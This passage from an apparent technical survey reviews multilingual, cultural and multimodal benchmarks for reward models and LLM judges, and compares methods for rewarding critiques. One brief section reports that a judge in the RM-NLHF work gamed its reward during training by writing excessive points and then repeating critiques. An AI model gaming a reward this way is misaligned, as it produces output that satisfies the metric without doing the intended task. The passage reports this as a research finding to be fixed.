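To reduce the bias, Zhang and colleagues trained a judge called DIBJudge that encodes its input in two separate channels. The judge uses only the first channel to write its evaluation. During training, the second channel learns to capture the two properties linked to translationese, and a penalty discourages the channels from carrying the same information. The loss is

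loss = judging loss + β × compression + γ × failure to capture the bias + λ × overlap between channels

where β, γ and λ are weights. The compression term limits how much detail the first channel keeps.

The separation seems to work. A simple classifier told human from machine text 96.1% of the time using the second channel, but only 50.3% of the time using the first, which is no better than guessing. With an ordinary fine-tuned judge, it was right 82.4% of the time.

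The table shows how bias severity changed from ordinary supervised fine-tuning to DIBJudge in the setting with errors.

| Source of the texts | High-resource languages | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 7.4% → 1.2% | 8.5% → 1.3% | 11.7% → 9.7% |
| Aya | 10.3% → 4.3% | 13.8% → 5.5% | 26.6% → 16.4% |
| XL-Sum | 8.6% → 2.2% | 12.3% → 1.2% | 16.8% → 6.9% |

The improvement was proportionally smallest in low-resource languages on all three sources, although the paper describes it as strongest there. The paper also reports an average reduction of 80% on Belebele, but the reduction calculated from these figures is about 62%.

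The 8-billion-parameter DIBJudge was also more accurate than mR3-8B, which had the same training data and starting model. It scored 91.4% against 88.6% on M-RewardBench, and 87.5% against 85.3% on MM-Eval. The correlation between an answer's length and its rating fell from 0.55 under ordinary fine-tuning to 0.31, although DIBJudge's training did not target length. The method therefore seems to reduce reliance on surface features more generally.

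### Cultural knowledge or cultural labels?

Natural wording isn't enough if an answer gets local customs wrong. An earlier paper by the same lead authors, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, introduced CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, each represented by one language. The prompts cover four areas:

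- **Commonsense knowledge:** customs and widely shared beliefs, from two collections of cultural facts.
- **Values:** questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.
- **Safety:** prompts from multilingual collections of toxic text.
- **Language:** idioms and their meanings.

For CARB, GPT-4o turned cultural facts into questions and translated English material, and three people then corrected the prompts. The benchmark therefore depends partly on translation, although its subject matter is local.

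For each prompt, language models wrote one good answer using a relevant cultural reference and three worse ones using mismatched references. The reward model has to pick the good answer, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Human annotators checked 200 sets of answers per culture and agreed with the intended labels more than 80% of the time.

The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%, and the best scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 73.0%. Safety was the easiest area and values the hardest. Qwen3-235B scored 83.4% on the German questions and 71.5% on the English ones. Each culture has different questions, so the gap doesn't show that the model understands German culture better.

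#### Changing the custom or changing the wording

A reward model could do well on CARB by looking for the name of the right country. Zhang and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by editing answers to 100 commonsense questions from each of three cultures: Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Suppose an answer states that in Chinese culture, a clock is an unlucky gift. The four edits would work as follows:

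| Edit | Example | Desired effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cultural fact | Replace "clock" with "tea" | Large |
| Remove the cultural label | Delete "in Chinese culture" | Small |
| Rephrase | "People in China avoid giving clocks" | Small |
| Change the language | Give the same answer in another language | Small |

Of the ten models tested, the best scalar reward model and the two best generative ones changed their scores a lot when the fact was changed and only a little after the other edits. The other seven models' scores depended more on labels, wording or language than on whether the custom was correct.

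The evidence is better for the scalar reward models, because the researchers measured changes in their scores. For the generative models, they measured how likely the model was to write each answer, which may differ from how it would judge the answer. Language can also affect how useful a reply is. A user who asks in Arabic usually wants a reply in Arabic, so a lower score for a Spanish reply could be sensible.

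#### Damage that a translated benchmark misses

CARB also shows a drawback of training judges on a narrow set of tasks. The table compares judges built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese.

| Judge | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained as a judge | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 with its original training data | 77.8% | 54.6% |
| RM-R1 retrained on multilingual and cultural data | 79.2% | 75.5% |
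| Think-as-Locals, trained on the same data as the row above | 80.4% | 78.8% |

RM-R1's original training slightly raised its score on M-RewardBench but lowered its CARB score by 8 points. A developer who checked only M-RewardBench, which is translated, would have missed the loss. Retraining on different data raised the CARB score by 21 points, so RM-R1's method did not make the original loss inevitable. Some of the gain may come from similarities between CARB and the new training data, part of which the same team prepared.

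Think-as-Locals, the team's own method, has the judge write cultural criteria before its verdict and rewards criteria that make the right verdict more likely. The method added another 3 points.

### Training judges in many languages

M-Prometheus, an early attempt to train multilingual judges, extends the English judge Prometheus 2 with about 480,000 training examples in six languages. Anugraha and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 scored 72.1% in English and 67.3% across the 23 languages of M-RewardBench. M-Prometheus of the same size scored 76.8% and 77.5%, so it did no worse outside English. However, the two judges have different starting models, and Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B did almost as well as M-Prometheus on M-RewardBench (77.9% against 78.0%). M-Prometheus led more clearly on MM-Eval, 69.4% to 65.6%.

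mR3 covers far more languages and three evaluation formats: pointwise, pairwise and yes-or-no. Anugraha and colleagues had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, write three critiques of every example:

1. with instructions and reasoning in English
2. with instructions in the language of the example and reasoning in English
3. with both in the language of the example

They kept an example only if all three critiques reached the right verdict and a smaller model got it wrong at least once in five attempts. This left 441,000 examples, from which they selected 100,000 for supervised fine-tuning, ordered from easiest to hardest. They found reinforcement learning less effective, in contrast to the results for JudgeLRM and J4R on English benchmarks.

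An earlier judge called R3, trained only on English, gives a useful comparison. All three models below are versions of Qwen3-8B.

| Training | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 86.6% | 82.0% |
| English only (R3) | 88.8% | 85.9% | 80.0% |
| 72 languages (mR3) | 90.5% | 88.4% | 84.8% |

English-only training left the English score unchanged and slightly lowered the other two. mR3's training raised all three, but it raised the English score by nearly as much as the M-RewardBench score, so the gap between them did not narrow much. mR3 also had about seven times as many training examples as R3, so the number of languages may not explain its whole lead.

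#### Should a judge reason in English?

Anugraha and colleagues tested judges with the same three combinations of languages. The judges did best with English instructions and English reasoning, both before and after training. Judges reasoning in the language of the example did worst before training but improved the most, and after training they did better than untrained judges reasoning in English. A developer who wants critiques that local users can read therefore still loses some accuracy, but less than before training.

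Twenty native speakers of 12 languages also rated the critiques from 1 to 3. When mR3-14B reasoned in the annotators' language, its critiques averaged 2.78 for factual accuracy and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the untrained Qwen3-14B. The annotators found mR3's critiques more concise, fluent and culturally appropriate. Several preferred reading critiques in their own language rather than in English.

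Anugraha and colleagues report that annotators preferred mR3's reasoning even in very low-resource languages absent from its training data. This is encouraging evidence of generalisation, but most languages had one or two annotators, and the finding concerns the quality of the critiques, not the accuracy of the verdicts.

#### Using English preferences in other languages

A reward model may not need preference data in every language. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained on English preferences, to improve two policies in seven European languages. Each policy generated 64 answers to a prompt, and the reward model's scores determined which two formed a preference pair for DPO. Because DPO uses only the order of the two answers, scores don't have to be comparable between languages such as Danish and Italian.

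After training on all seven languages together, the larger policy, EuroLLM-9B, matched or beat its original scores on structured tests in six of them. Two judges each preferred its open-ended answers to the original model's more than half the time in all seven. For the smaller policy, one judge preferred the new answers in every language, while the other slightly preferred the old ones in Danish and English. The experiment shows that English preferences can transfer between fairly similar, well-resourced languages, but Yoruba or Khmer would be a much harder test.

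### What the benchmarks leave out

The table compares where the main tests get their text and labels.

| Benchmark | Languages | Source of text | Source of labels | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench, main part | 23 | Machine translation of RewardBench | Original English labels, with native-speaker checks in three languages | Chat, safety, reasoning |
| M-RewardBench, translation part | German and Chinese, to and from English | Existing translation tests | Human ratings | Choosing the better translation |
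| MM-Eval | 18 | Translated and native material | Varies by task | General and language-specific tasks |
| CARB | 10 | Cultural collections, surveys and idioms, partly translated by GPT-4o | Set when the answers were written, with human checks | Knowledge, values, safety, idioms |
| Translationese tests | Up to 30 per source | Human texts and back-translations | The human version counts as better | Reading, instructions, summaries |

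None of these tests combines a wide range of low-resource languages with questions from local users and preferences from native speakers. A test that did would best show whether a reward model suits the people who will use the policy trained with it.

The tests also focus on choosing between answers, so they provide little evidence of whether a judge that scores sensibly in English would use the same scale in Thai. They also lack reference critiques by native speakers, which researchers would need to measure spurious correctness in each language. HelpSteer3's multilingual pairs have expert critiques but cover only about a dozen languages.

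Researchers also have to choose between parallel questions, like those in M-RewardBench, and questions written for each language. They could avoid this choice by having native speakers of several languages write questions and answers, translating each set into all the other languages, and having native speakers of those languages label the answers again. If a judge did worse on the questions written in Swahili even when they were translated into English, the likely problem would be the subject matter, but if it did badly on them only in Swahili, the likely problem would be the language.

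## How well do preference benchmarks cover images, video and audio?

Preference benchmarks cover written answers about images fairly well, at least in English. They cover generated images less well, and video and audio only thinly. Training on text usually makes judges better at assessing written answers about images, but it helps much less with checking those answers against the image, and less reliably with assessing generated images.

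### Judging text about an image and judging an image

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a dog tied to a bench and asks what it shows. One answer mentions the dog, the leash and the bench. The other also mentions an inscription that isn't on the bench. The judge compares two texts and has to check both against the photo. A common error is to reward the answer with the invented detail, which researchers call a hallucination.

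Suppose a user asks an image generator for a dog tied to a bench and gets two pictures. The judge has no written answer to check, and must detect that the leash in one picture isn't attached to anything, then weigh that flaw against the picture's composition and style. Taste matters more here because both pictures may fit the request.

Researchers call the first kind of task "understanding" and the second "generation", including for video and sound. Most judges for either kind are vision-language models, which use a component called an encoder to convert images into a form the language model can process alongside text.

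### The main benchmarks

*VL-RewardBench* is an early benchmark for written answers about images. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes it as covering general questions about images, hallucination and reasoning. *MJ-Bench*, an early benchmark for generated images, tests how well they match the prompt, as well as their safety, quality and social bias.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a larger test of written answers, labelled by experts. The best models at its release, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%. MM-RLHF-RewardBench is much smaller but includes questions about videos. It also has a stricter measure, Acc+, which is the share of questions for which a model ranks every pair of answers correctly (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning What Matters*).

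Three newer benchmarks are broader. Omni-RewardBench, from *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), covers text, images, video, sound and 3D objects. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) focuses on generated images and on answers that mix text with images. MM-JudgeBench, from *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026), combines images with 25 languages.

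| Benchmark | Material | Tasks | Size | Source of labels | High score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | Text about images | General questions, hallucination, reasoning | About 1,240 pairs | Models, checked by people | 84.4% (BaseReward, two models combined) |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Text about images | Correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety, visual questions | 5,211 pairs | Experts | 91.1% (Gemini 3 Pro, average of four category scores) |
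| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Text about images and videos | Multiple choice, short and long answers, safety, video | 170 pairs | People | 92.9% (BaseReward, two models combined) |
| MJ-Bench | Generated images | Match to prompt, safety, quality, bias | – | Models, checked by people | 82.2% on safety (MT-RL-Judge) |
| Omni-RewardBench | Text, images, video, sound, 3D | Nine tasks with written criteria | 3,725 pairs | Three doctoral students | 65.4% with ties (Omni-RewardModel-BT) |
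| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Generated and edited images, mixed answers | Image generation, editing, mixed text and images, visual reasoning | 4,000 pairs | Professional annotators | 74–80%, depending on the task (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| MM-JudgeBench | Text about images and charts | VL-RewardBench's tasks and chart questions | About 61,000 pairs in 25 languages | VL-RewardBench's labels, and GPT-5 for charts | 81.3% on the VL-RewardBench part (GPT-5) |

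The scores in the last column come from different papers and are not all calculated the same way. The 91.1% for Gemini 3 Pro is an average of four category scores. GPT-4o gets 74.9% by that method, but its official overall score is 71.5%, so part of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and older published results comes from the difference in calculation.

BaseReward's score of 92.9% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench is also limited as evidence. The benchmark has only 170 pairs, so the margin of error is about four points either way. BaseReward's training data also includes pairs from MM-RLHF, the dataset the benchmark was built from, so the score doesn't show how well the model performs on unfamiliar material.

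Models can score below chance on VL-RewardBench. Chen and colleagues list a score of 21.8% on hallucination for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Guessing would score about 50%, so unless most of its outputs were unusable, this model usually chose the answer with the invented detail. Such answers tend to look more thorough, and a judge that doesn't check the image has no basis for rejecting them.

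### Generated images and mixed answers

Judges of generated images have to stay accurate as image generators improve. Hu and colleagues collected answers from 23 recent models and agents, with 1,000 pairs for each of the four tasks. ImageReward, a 2023 reward model trained on human choices between images, picked the better generated image in only 54.0% of pairs. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a judge, did so in 74.4%.

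People agreed with each other on about 95% of the pairs in the three generation tasks, but the gap between people and AI judges is partly due to how the researchers chose the pairs. They first discarded pairs on which nine AI judges almost all agreed, which removed the easy cases and lowered the judges' scores. They then discarded pairs on which the human annotators disagreed or had no clear preference, which raised human agreement. About half of the labelled pairs remained. A random sample of pairs would show a smaller gap.

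The benchmark's visual reasoning task tests whether judges can detect bad reasoning behind a right answer. In each pair, the preferred solution has the right answer and reasoning that three annotators accepted. The other has either a wrong answer or the right answer with major errors in its reasoning.

Some solutions in this task include sketches or edited images, and the judges strongly favoured them. The judges' accuracy was 28 to 49 points higher when the better solution contained an image than when it was text only. An image therefore acts as a surface feature, much as length does in text. A policy trained with such a judge would learn to add drawings whether or not they help.

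Judges also agreed with people up to 12 points more often when the two answers came from different models than when they came from the same one. One reason may be that answers from the same model are closer in quality. Judges may also rely on the typical look of a stronger model's output, which doesn't help when one model made both pictures.

### Nine tasks and written criteria

Omni-RewardBench has four understanding tasks and five generation tasks. In the understanding tasks, the prompt is either plain text or a question about an image, a video or a sound clip, and the judge compares written answers. In the generation tasks, the judge compares two images, videos, sounds, 3D objects or edits of an existing image.

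For each pair, an annotator wrote a free-form criterion specific to the prompt. For a picture of a lighthouse, one criterion might be that the lamp is lit, and another that the picture looks like a watercolour. As in RMGAP, a reward model with fixed preferences can't do well on both.

The annotators could also label a pair as a tie, so a judge that guessed among the three verdicts would be right about a third of the time. The models tested averaged 67.3% accuracy on text and 55.3% on generated images, but only 34.8% on generated sound.

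Jin and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best model, with an average of 66.5%, but that average covers only seven of the nine tasks because Claude couldn't process sound. GPT-4o averages 67.8% on the same seven tasks, but its published average is 64.6% because it includes the two difficult audio tasks. The highest average across all nine tasks was 65.4%, from the team's own scalar reward model, Omni-RewardModel-BT.

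#### Skills that go together

Jin and colleagues found that models' scores on text, image and video understanding correlated with one another at 0.8 to 0.9, so a model that is good at judging answers about images is likely to be good at judging answers about videos. Scores on generated images, videos and 3D objects also correlated with one another, mostly at 0.7 to 0.8.

A correlation across models doesn't show that learning one task improves another, since larger models may do better at everything. The same paper provides better evidence from an experiment in which the researchers trained versions of MiniCPM-o-2.6, a small model that accepts text, images and sound, on different parts of their data. The table averages the published task scores within each group.

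| Training data | Four understanding tasks | Five generation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | 66.3% | 49.8% |
| Answers about images only | 67.7% | 51.8% |
| Generated images and videos only | 52.2% | 61.7% |
| All of the data | 68.7% | 62.7% |

Training transferred well within each group and poorly between groups. The version trained only on text was almost as good at the understanding tasks as the version trained on all the data, but it scored 12 points lower on the generation tasks than the version trained on generated images and videos. That version, in turn, judged plain text worse than the model did before any training.

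The untrained model averaged 46.7% over all nine tasks, against 57.1% after training on text. Some of that gain comes from the scoring method. The trained versions output numbers, and the researchers counted close scores as ties, choosing the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy. The untrained model had to declare ties in words, with no cut-off to adjust. On generated sound, its score rose from 21.9% to about 56% whether the training data was text or pictures. Because the gain was almost the same for both, much of it probably comes from the change in scoring.

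When the researchers removed the training examples with written criteria and kept only general preferences, the average over nine tasks fell from 65.4% to 58.7%.

### Video and sound

Several 2026 papers address gaps in the coverage of video and sound. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that earlier work on reward models neglected questions about videos because good preference data was scarce. *VA-Judger* (2026), which covers videos generated together with their sound, points out that two widely used reward models were trained on images and videos but never on comparisons between videos with sound. Such a model could approve the picture and the soundtrack separately but miss that the sound of a door slamming comes a second before the door closes.

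Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present *Omni-RewardBench*, a different benchmark from the one of the same name by Jin and colleagues. They tested more than 20 models on text, sound and vision and found three common failures. A model may misperceive the material, rely too heavily on one medium, or fail to combine visual and audio information.

*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) describes a reward that favoured images over sound. A judge scored a model's descriptions of what it saw and heard. Although both scores counted equally towards the reward, the judge awarded the visual score about three times as often as the audio score. Training with this reward made the model's answers depend more on images, while the influence of sound stayed the same.

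Judges also assess computer use from a series of screenshots. *OSReward* (2026) tests 27 vision-language models, which are given the last five states of an attempted task, with the agent's reasoning and actions, and decide whether the agent succeeded. This takes a different skill from comparing two answers, because the judge has to work out what the agent did from a partial record.

### Does training on text help with images?

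Text preferences are far more plentiful than preferences about images, so developers would save a great deal of labelling if judging skill carried over. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, built a training method on this idea. MSRL stands for multi-stage reinforcement learning, and it has three stages:

1. **Text:** the judge imitates 40,000 written critiques from HelpSteer3, then trains by reinforcement learning on 400,000 pairs of text answers.
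2. **Captions:** GPT-5 describes the images and videos in 20,000 preference pairs, and the judge trains on the descriptions. It then learns to reproduce its best critiques while looking at the real images and videos.
3. **Images and videos:** the judge trains by reinforcement learning on another 20,000 pairs with the original material.

The text pairs came with synthetic critiques, but Wang and colleagues used only the labels for reinforcement learning. They had found that imitating critiques at scale did less for generalisation. This agrees with the text results for JudgeLRM and J4R.

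They then removed one part of the training at a time. The table gives accuracy on VL-RewardBench for an 8-billion-parameter judge. They trained the baseline on the same image and video preferences, but without the rest of the method.

| Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.2% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| Full method | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
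| Without the text stage | 62.7% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Without training on captions | 73.2% | 76.3% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Without moving from captions to images | 72.4% | 75.8% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Without the final stage | 70.8% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

The text stage mattered most. Removing it lowered scores by 7.1 points on average and by 12.7 points on general questions, but by less than five points on hallucination and reasoning. Text training seems to have improved the judge's ability to predict which answers people prefer more than its ability to check answers against an image.

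The ablation can't show which part of the text stage helped, because removing the stage also removed the 40,000 critiques. No row describes a judge trained on text alone, either. Even without the final stage, the judge had been trained on labels for image and video pairs, through the captions, and had been trained to critique the images themselves.

The full method also scored higher than the baseline on GenAI-Bench, a collection of human preferences between generated images and videos. Scores rose from 70.2% to 75.7% on images and from 68.3% to 81.4% on videos. The later training stages included generated images and videos, so these gains don't show that text training alone would have been enough.

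#### Text preferences in a scalar reward model

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate scalar reward model on each of 11 datasets, so text training can be examined in isolation. All the models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the table shows five of them. The hallucination column is part of VL-RewardBench, and RewardBench contains only text.

| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Its hallucination part | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | RewardBench |
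|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPR, 2 million pairs with images | 78.7% | 95.5% | 64.1% | 69.9% |
| RLAIF-V, 83,000 pairs with images | 73.2% | 92.4% | 72.4% | 71.4% |
| R1-Reward, 200,000 pairs with images | 75.6% | 78.4% | 89.4% | 76.6% |
| Ultra-Hard, 63,000 text pairs | 56.1% | 62.6% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-2, 378,000 text pairs | 59.8% | 57.6% | 80.0% | 81.6% |

Whether text training appears to transfer depends on the benchmark. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the two reward models trained on text beat two of the three trained on images. On VL-RewardBench, the text-trained models scored at least 13 points below all three. The gap was widest on hallucination, where they were only somewhat better than chance. Text pairs never require a reward model to use an image, so it makes sense that these models did not learn to.

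Zhang and colleagues also tested whether image data helps with text. A reward model trained on four text and three image datasets did no better on text benchmarks than one trained on the four text datasets alone. Reward models built on text-only language models and trained on the same text data did better than both. They therefore recommend using one reward model for text and another for images, with the training system choosing between them according to the input.

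#### A thousand text critiques

In *Flex-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer judging skill with little data by fine-tuning vision-language models on about 1,000 critiques that JudgeLRM-7B had written of text answers. The table gives results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, which has 14 kinds of image task. LLaVA-Critic is a judge trained specifically on images.

| Judge | Judge training | Correlation with human scores | Accuracy on pairs, excluding ties |
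|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 0.17 | 42.5% |
| Flex-VL-7B, built on the model above | About 1,000 text critiques | 0.33 | 65.5% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 113,000 examples with images | 0.31 | 68.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.39 | 66.8% |

Flex-VL-7B came close to LLaVA-Critic even though its judge training included no images. Before that training, the model scored below 50% when choosing between two answers, which suggests that it often called a tie or failed to give a usable verdict. Some of the 23-point gain from training may come from learning to state a clear choice.

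As Ko and colleagues added more text examples, the judge improved on text benchmarks but got worse on images, apparently because it was losing some of its ability to process them. MSRL used 400,000 text pairs without this problem. It used reinforcement learning for most of its text training and froze the parts of the model that process images, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which choice mattered.

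Ko and colleagues also rewrote the critiques to cover single scores as well as pairs, and scales of 1 to 5 as well as 1 to 10. They report that the resulting judge handled new instructions better and could rank several answers, which it had not been trained to do. This is some of the most direct evidence that varied formats in training help a judge generalise, but the researchers varied the task and the scale and left the layout of the reasoning largely unchanged.

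### Do critiques help with images?

Zhang and colleagues compared scalar reward models with judges on the same 200,000 or so pairs with images. GPT-4o wrote the critiques for the models that needed them. The last column is the average across all Multimodal RewardBench categories except safety.

| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Without safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 75.6% | 64.5% | 68.1% |
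| Writes a critique, then a separate layer scores it | 62.8% | 63.9% | 61.4% |
| Judge, verdict only | 73.1% | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Judge, critique and verdict | 64.1% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning (R1-Reward) | 71.4% | 82.2% | 79.3% |

Training a judge to imitate GPT-4o's critiques lowered its accuracy on VL-RewardBench by nine points compared with training it only on the verdicts. On Multimodal RewardBench, the gain from imitation came almost entirely from the safety category, where the judge with critiques scored 95.7% and the scalar model 42.9%. In the other categories, the scalar model and the two judges without reinforcement learning scored within a point of each other. Reinforcement learning then improved the judge on both benchmarks.

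Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety result to knowledge already in the vision-language model, and they expect a scalar model to catch up if it is trained on more safety data. They also found that a critique-based model is limited by the quality of its critiques, and that human-written critiques had worked slightly better in earlier research. They chose the scalar design for BaseReward partly because it is much faster.

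### Images in 25 languages

MM-JudgeBench tests two changes at once, from text to images and from English to other languages. Laskar and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to translate VL-RewardBench's questions and answers into 24 languages while keeping the images the same. They added a second set of 30,000 pairs about charts. The judges evaluated each pair in both orders, and the scores average the two results. The table covers the VL-RewardBench part.

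| Judge | 25 languages | English | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 69.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 62.9% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 49.5% | 50.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.0% | 50.2% | 40.1% |

Most judge models scored lowest in Kazakh, the only low-resource language in the set, but scores varied much more between models than between languages. GPT-5 scored higher in Kazakh than any open model did in English.

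Average accuracy also does not show position bias, which was larger outside English for all three families of open models that Laskar and colleagues compared. They measured how much accuracy changed when the two answers swapped places. For InternVL-3.5, the change rose from 15.8 points in English to 31.2 outside it, and for Gemma 3 from 5.1 to 10.0.

Scores varied widely by type of question. GPT-5 scored 83.6% on hallucination and 87.7% on mathematical reasoning but 60.9% on general questions. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 73.4%, 68.5% and 49.7% on the same three categories. (The paper's text describes the Qwen scores as averages over all models, but its table shows they belong to this judge alone.) On general questions, the better answer is more often a matter of taste, and reward models trained on human or AI preferences do better there. BaseReward's two combined models scored 71.7% in English.

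#### A wrong verdict or an unusable one?

LLaVA-Critic was built to judge images, yet it scored no better than guessing, partly because of the required output format. The judges had to reply in JSON, a structured text format, and Laskar and colleagues counted any reply their program couldn't read as wrong. Only 69.3% of LLaVA-Critic's replies were valid, so it could not have scored above 69.3% even with perfect judgement.

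If that rate applies to the same replies, about 71% of its readable verdicts were correct (49.5 / 69.3), level with Qwen3-VL-32B. This estimate is probably too generous, since the pairs it answered validly may have been easier. Chen and colleagues also list a score of only 41.2% for LLaVA-Critic on the original English benchmark. The model does struggle with the output format, much as early text judges did outside their own format, but its judgement on these questions also seems weak.

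Invalid replies can't explain every low score. Gemma 3 12B gave a valid reply more than 99% of the time but was right in only 42.0% of cases.

#### Translations and labels

Laskar and colleagues repeated part of the test with weaker translation systems. Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 64.4% and then to 58.1%, a larger drop than most of the gaps between languages. A low score can therefore reflect poor translation rather than poor judging, as it did in the translated text benchmarks.

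The ranking of the Qwen judges stayed the same with all three translation systems. GPT-5's results also suggest that the best translations preserve the difference between good and bad answers. It scored only about a point lower in Kazakh than in English, and it should have done much worse if that difference had been lost. The weaker judges' losses in Kazakh are therefore more likely to reflect the judges than the translations, perhaps because these judges cope less well with slightly unnatural text.

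Human checks of the translations were limited. One person rated about 200 examples that a program had translated back into English, and found major errors in 0.5%. A native speaker checked 300 examples in Bengali and found no major errors, but no native speaker checked the Kazakh translations.

Scores on the chart questions need more caution because they measure agreement with GPT-5. The questions had no human labels, so Laskar and colleagues used GPT-5's verdicts as the correct answers. Three people reviewed 300 examples, and at least two of them agreed with GPT-5 in 93.5% of cases. The labels are therefore reasonable on average, but the review doesn't show whether the remaining errors favour judges with biases similar to GPT-5's.

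#### Training on labels without critiques

Laskar and colleagues also translated Multimodal RewardBench to make a training set of more than 100,000 examples. The set has no critiques, so they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the verdicts alone. On the VL-RewardBench part, the untrained model scored 14 points below the trained judge when it gave only a verdict, and 10 points below when it also gave a reason. The trained judge's accuracy of about 72% would put it above the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

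The researchers didn't train a judge on critiques for comparison, so this gain doesn't show that critiques are unnecessary. The prompt that asked for reasons also asked for the verdict first. If the judge followed this order, the four-point difference between the two prompts must come from something other than the written reason, such as the wording of the instructions. A fairer comparison would let the untrained model reason before its verdict.

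Laskar and colleagues also trained and tested their judge on pairs in the same format, with one image and two written answers. The supervised image judge in the MT-RL-Judge study lost its gains when the format changed. Testing Laskar and colleagues' judge on single answers or on pairs of generated images would show whether its 10-point gain also depends on the format.

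## Does rewarding the critique as well as the verdict help?

When training rewards the critique as well as the verdict, judges are far more likely to name the reasons people gave. Their verdicts are usually more accurate too, but the gain over verdict-only training ranges from almost nothing to nine percentage points, depending on the method and the benchmark. Four 2026 studies compare the two kinds of training, and all depend on reference critiques, which few preference datasets contain.

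### Four reward formulas

Lai and colleagues' method, R-Align, has the strictest rule. The judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and a meta-judge accepts its critique, and 0 otherwise. They used Gemini 3 Pro as the meta-judge in their tests, but querying it throughout training would have cost too much, so they used the open model GPT-OSS-120B for training instead.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced Rationale Consistency, multiply verdict correctness (0 or 1) by average precision. This measure, taken from search engines, gives more credit when good results come early. For each of the judge's reasons that matches a human one, they calculate the share of matching reasons in the list up to and including that one. They add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. In the Moon landing example, people objected that the friendly passage gives the wrong year and is much too long.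 A judge that reaches the correct verdict and lists four reasons, of which only the wrong year matches, scores (1/1) / 2 = 0.5 if the year comes first and (1/4) / 2 = 0.125 if it comes last.

RM-NLHF, from a different team (Wang and colleagues), keeps the ordinary reward of 1 for a right verdict and adds a bonus, λ, if the critique's main arguments are similar enough to those in a human critique. The team first rewarded the share of human arguments that the judge found, but the judge learned to write far too many points. Switching to the F1 score, which also penalises unmatched arguments, stopped this for a while. Later in training the judge began repeating the same critique, so the model that scores similarity now checks for repetition first.

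Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use two helper models. One writes up to five key points that a good critique of the pair should cover, and the other labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points,

score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

and a right verdict earns 1 + 0.5 × score. If the key points are the wrong year and the excessive length, a judge that mentions only the year scores 2/3 and earns 1.33. One that also praises the passage for being short scores 2/4 and earns 1.25. The score ignores anything the judge adds beyond the key points, so padding costs nothing, although the trained judge's critiques were about as long as those of the judges it was compared with.

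EnGRICH also uses the key points when all eight judgements of a pair are wrong, a case the judge would normally learn nothing from. It picks one of the judgements, shows the judge which points it missed or misstated, and asks for another attempt without revealing the right verdict. If the new verdict is right, the new judgement replaces the failed one, and the judge learns to produce it without the hints. The hints may still give the verdict away, since a hint that the passage has the wrong year leaves little doubt about which answer is worse.

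### The eight judgements again

In the earlier example of eight judgements, five correctly chose "1969", but only two of those pointed out the wrong year in the other answer. Under R-Align's rule, those two earn 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) ≈ 0.43. The table gives the GRPO advantages under this rule and under a bonus of 0.5 for only the two sound critiques.

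| Judgements | Verdict only | R-Align's rule | Bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, point out the wrong year | +0.77 | +1.73 | +1.22 |
| 3 right, praise clarity and brevity | +0.77 | −0.58 | +0.41 |
| 3 wrong | −1.29 | −0.58 | −1.22 |

R-Align's rule discourages the three lucky verdicts exactly as much as the three wrong ones. The bonus still reinforces them, but only a third as strongly as the sound judgements. (R-Align actually trains with PPO, a related algorithm that calculates advantages differently, so the numbers illustrate its reward and not its exact updates.)

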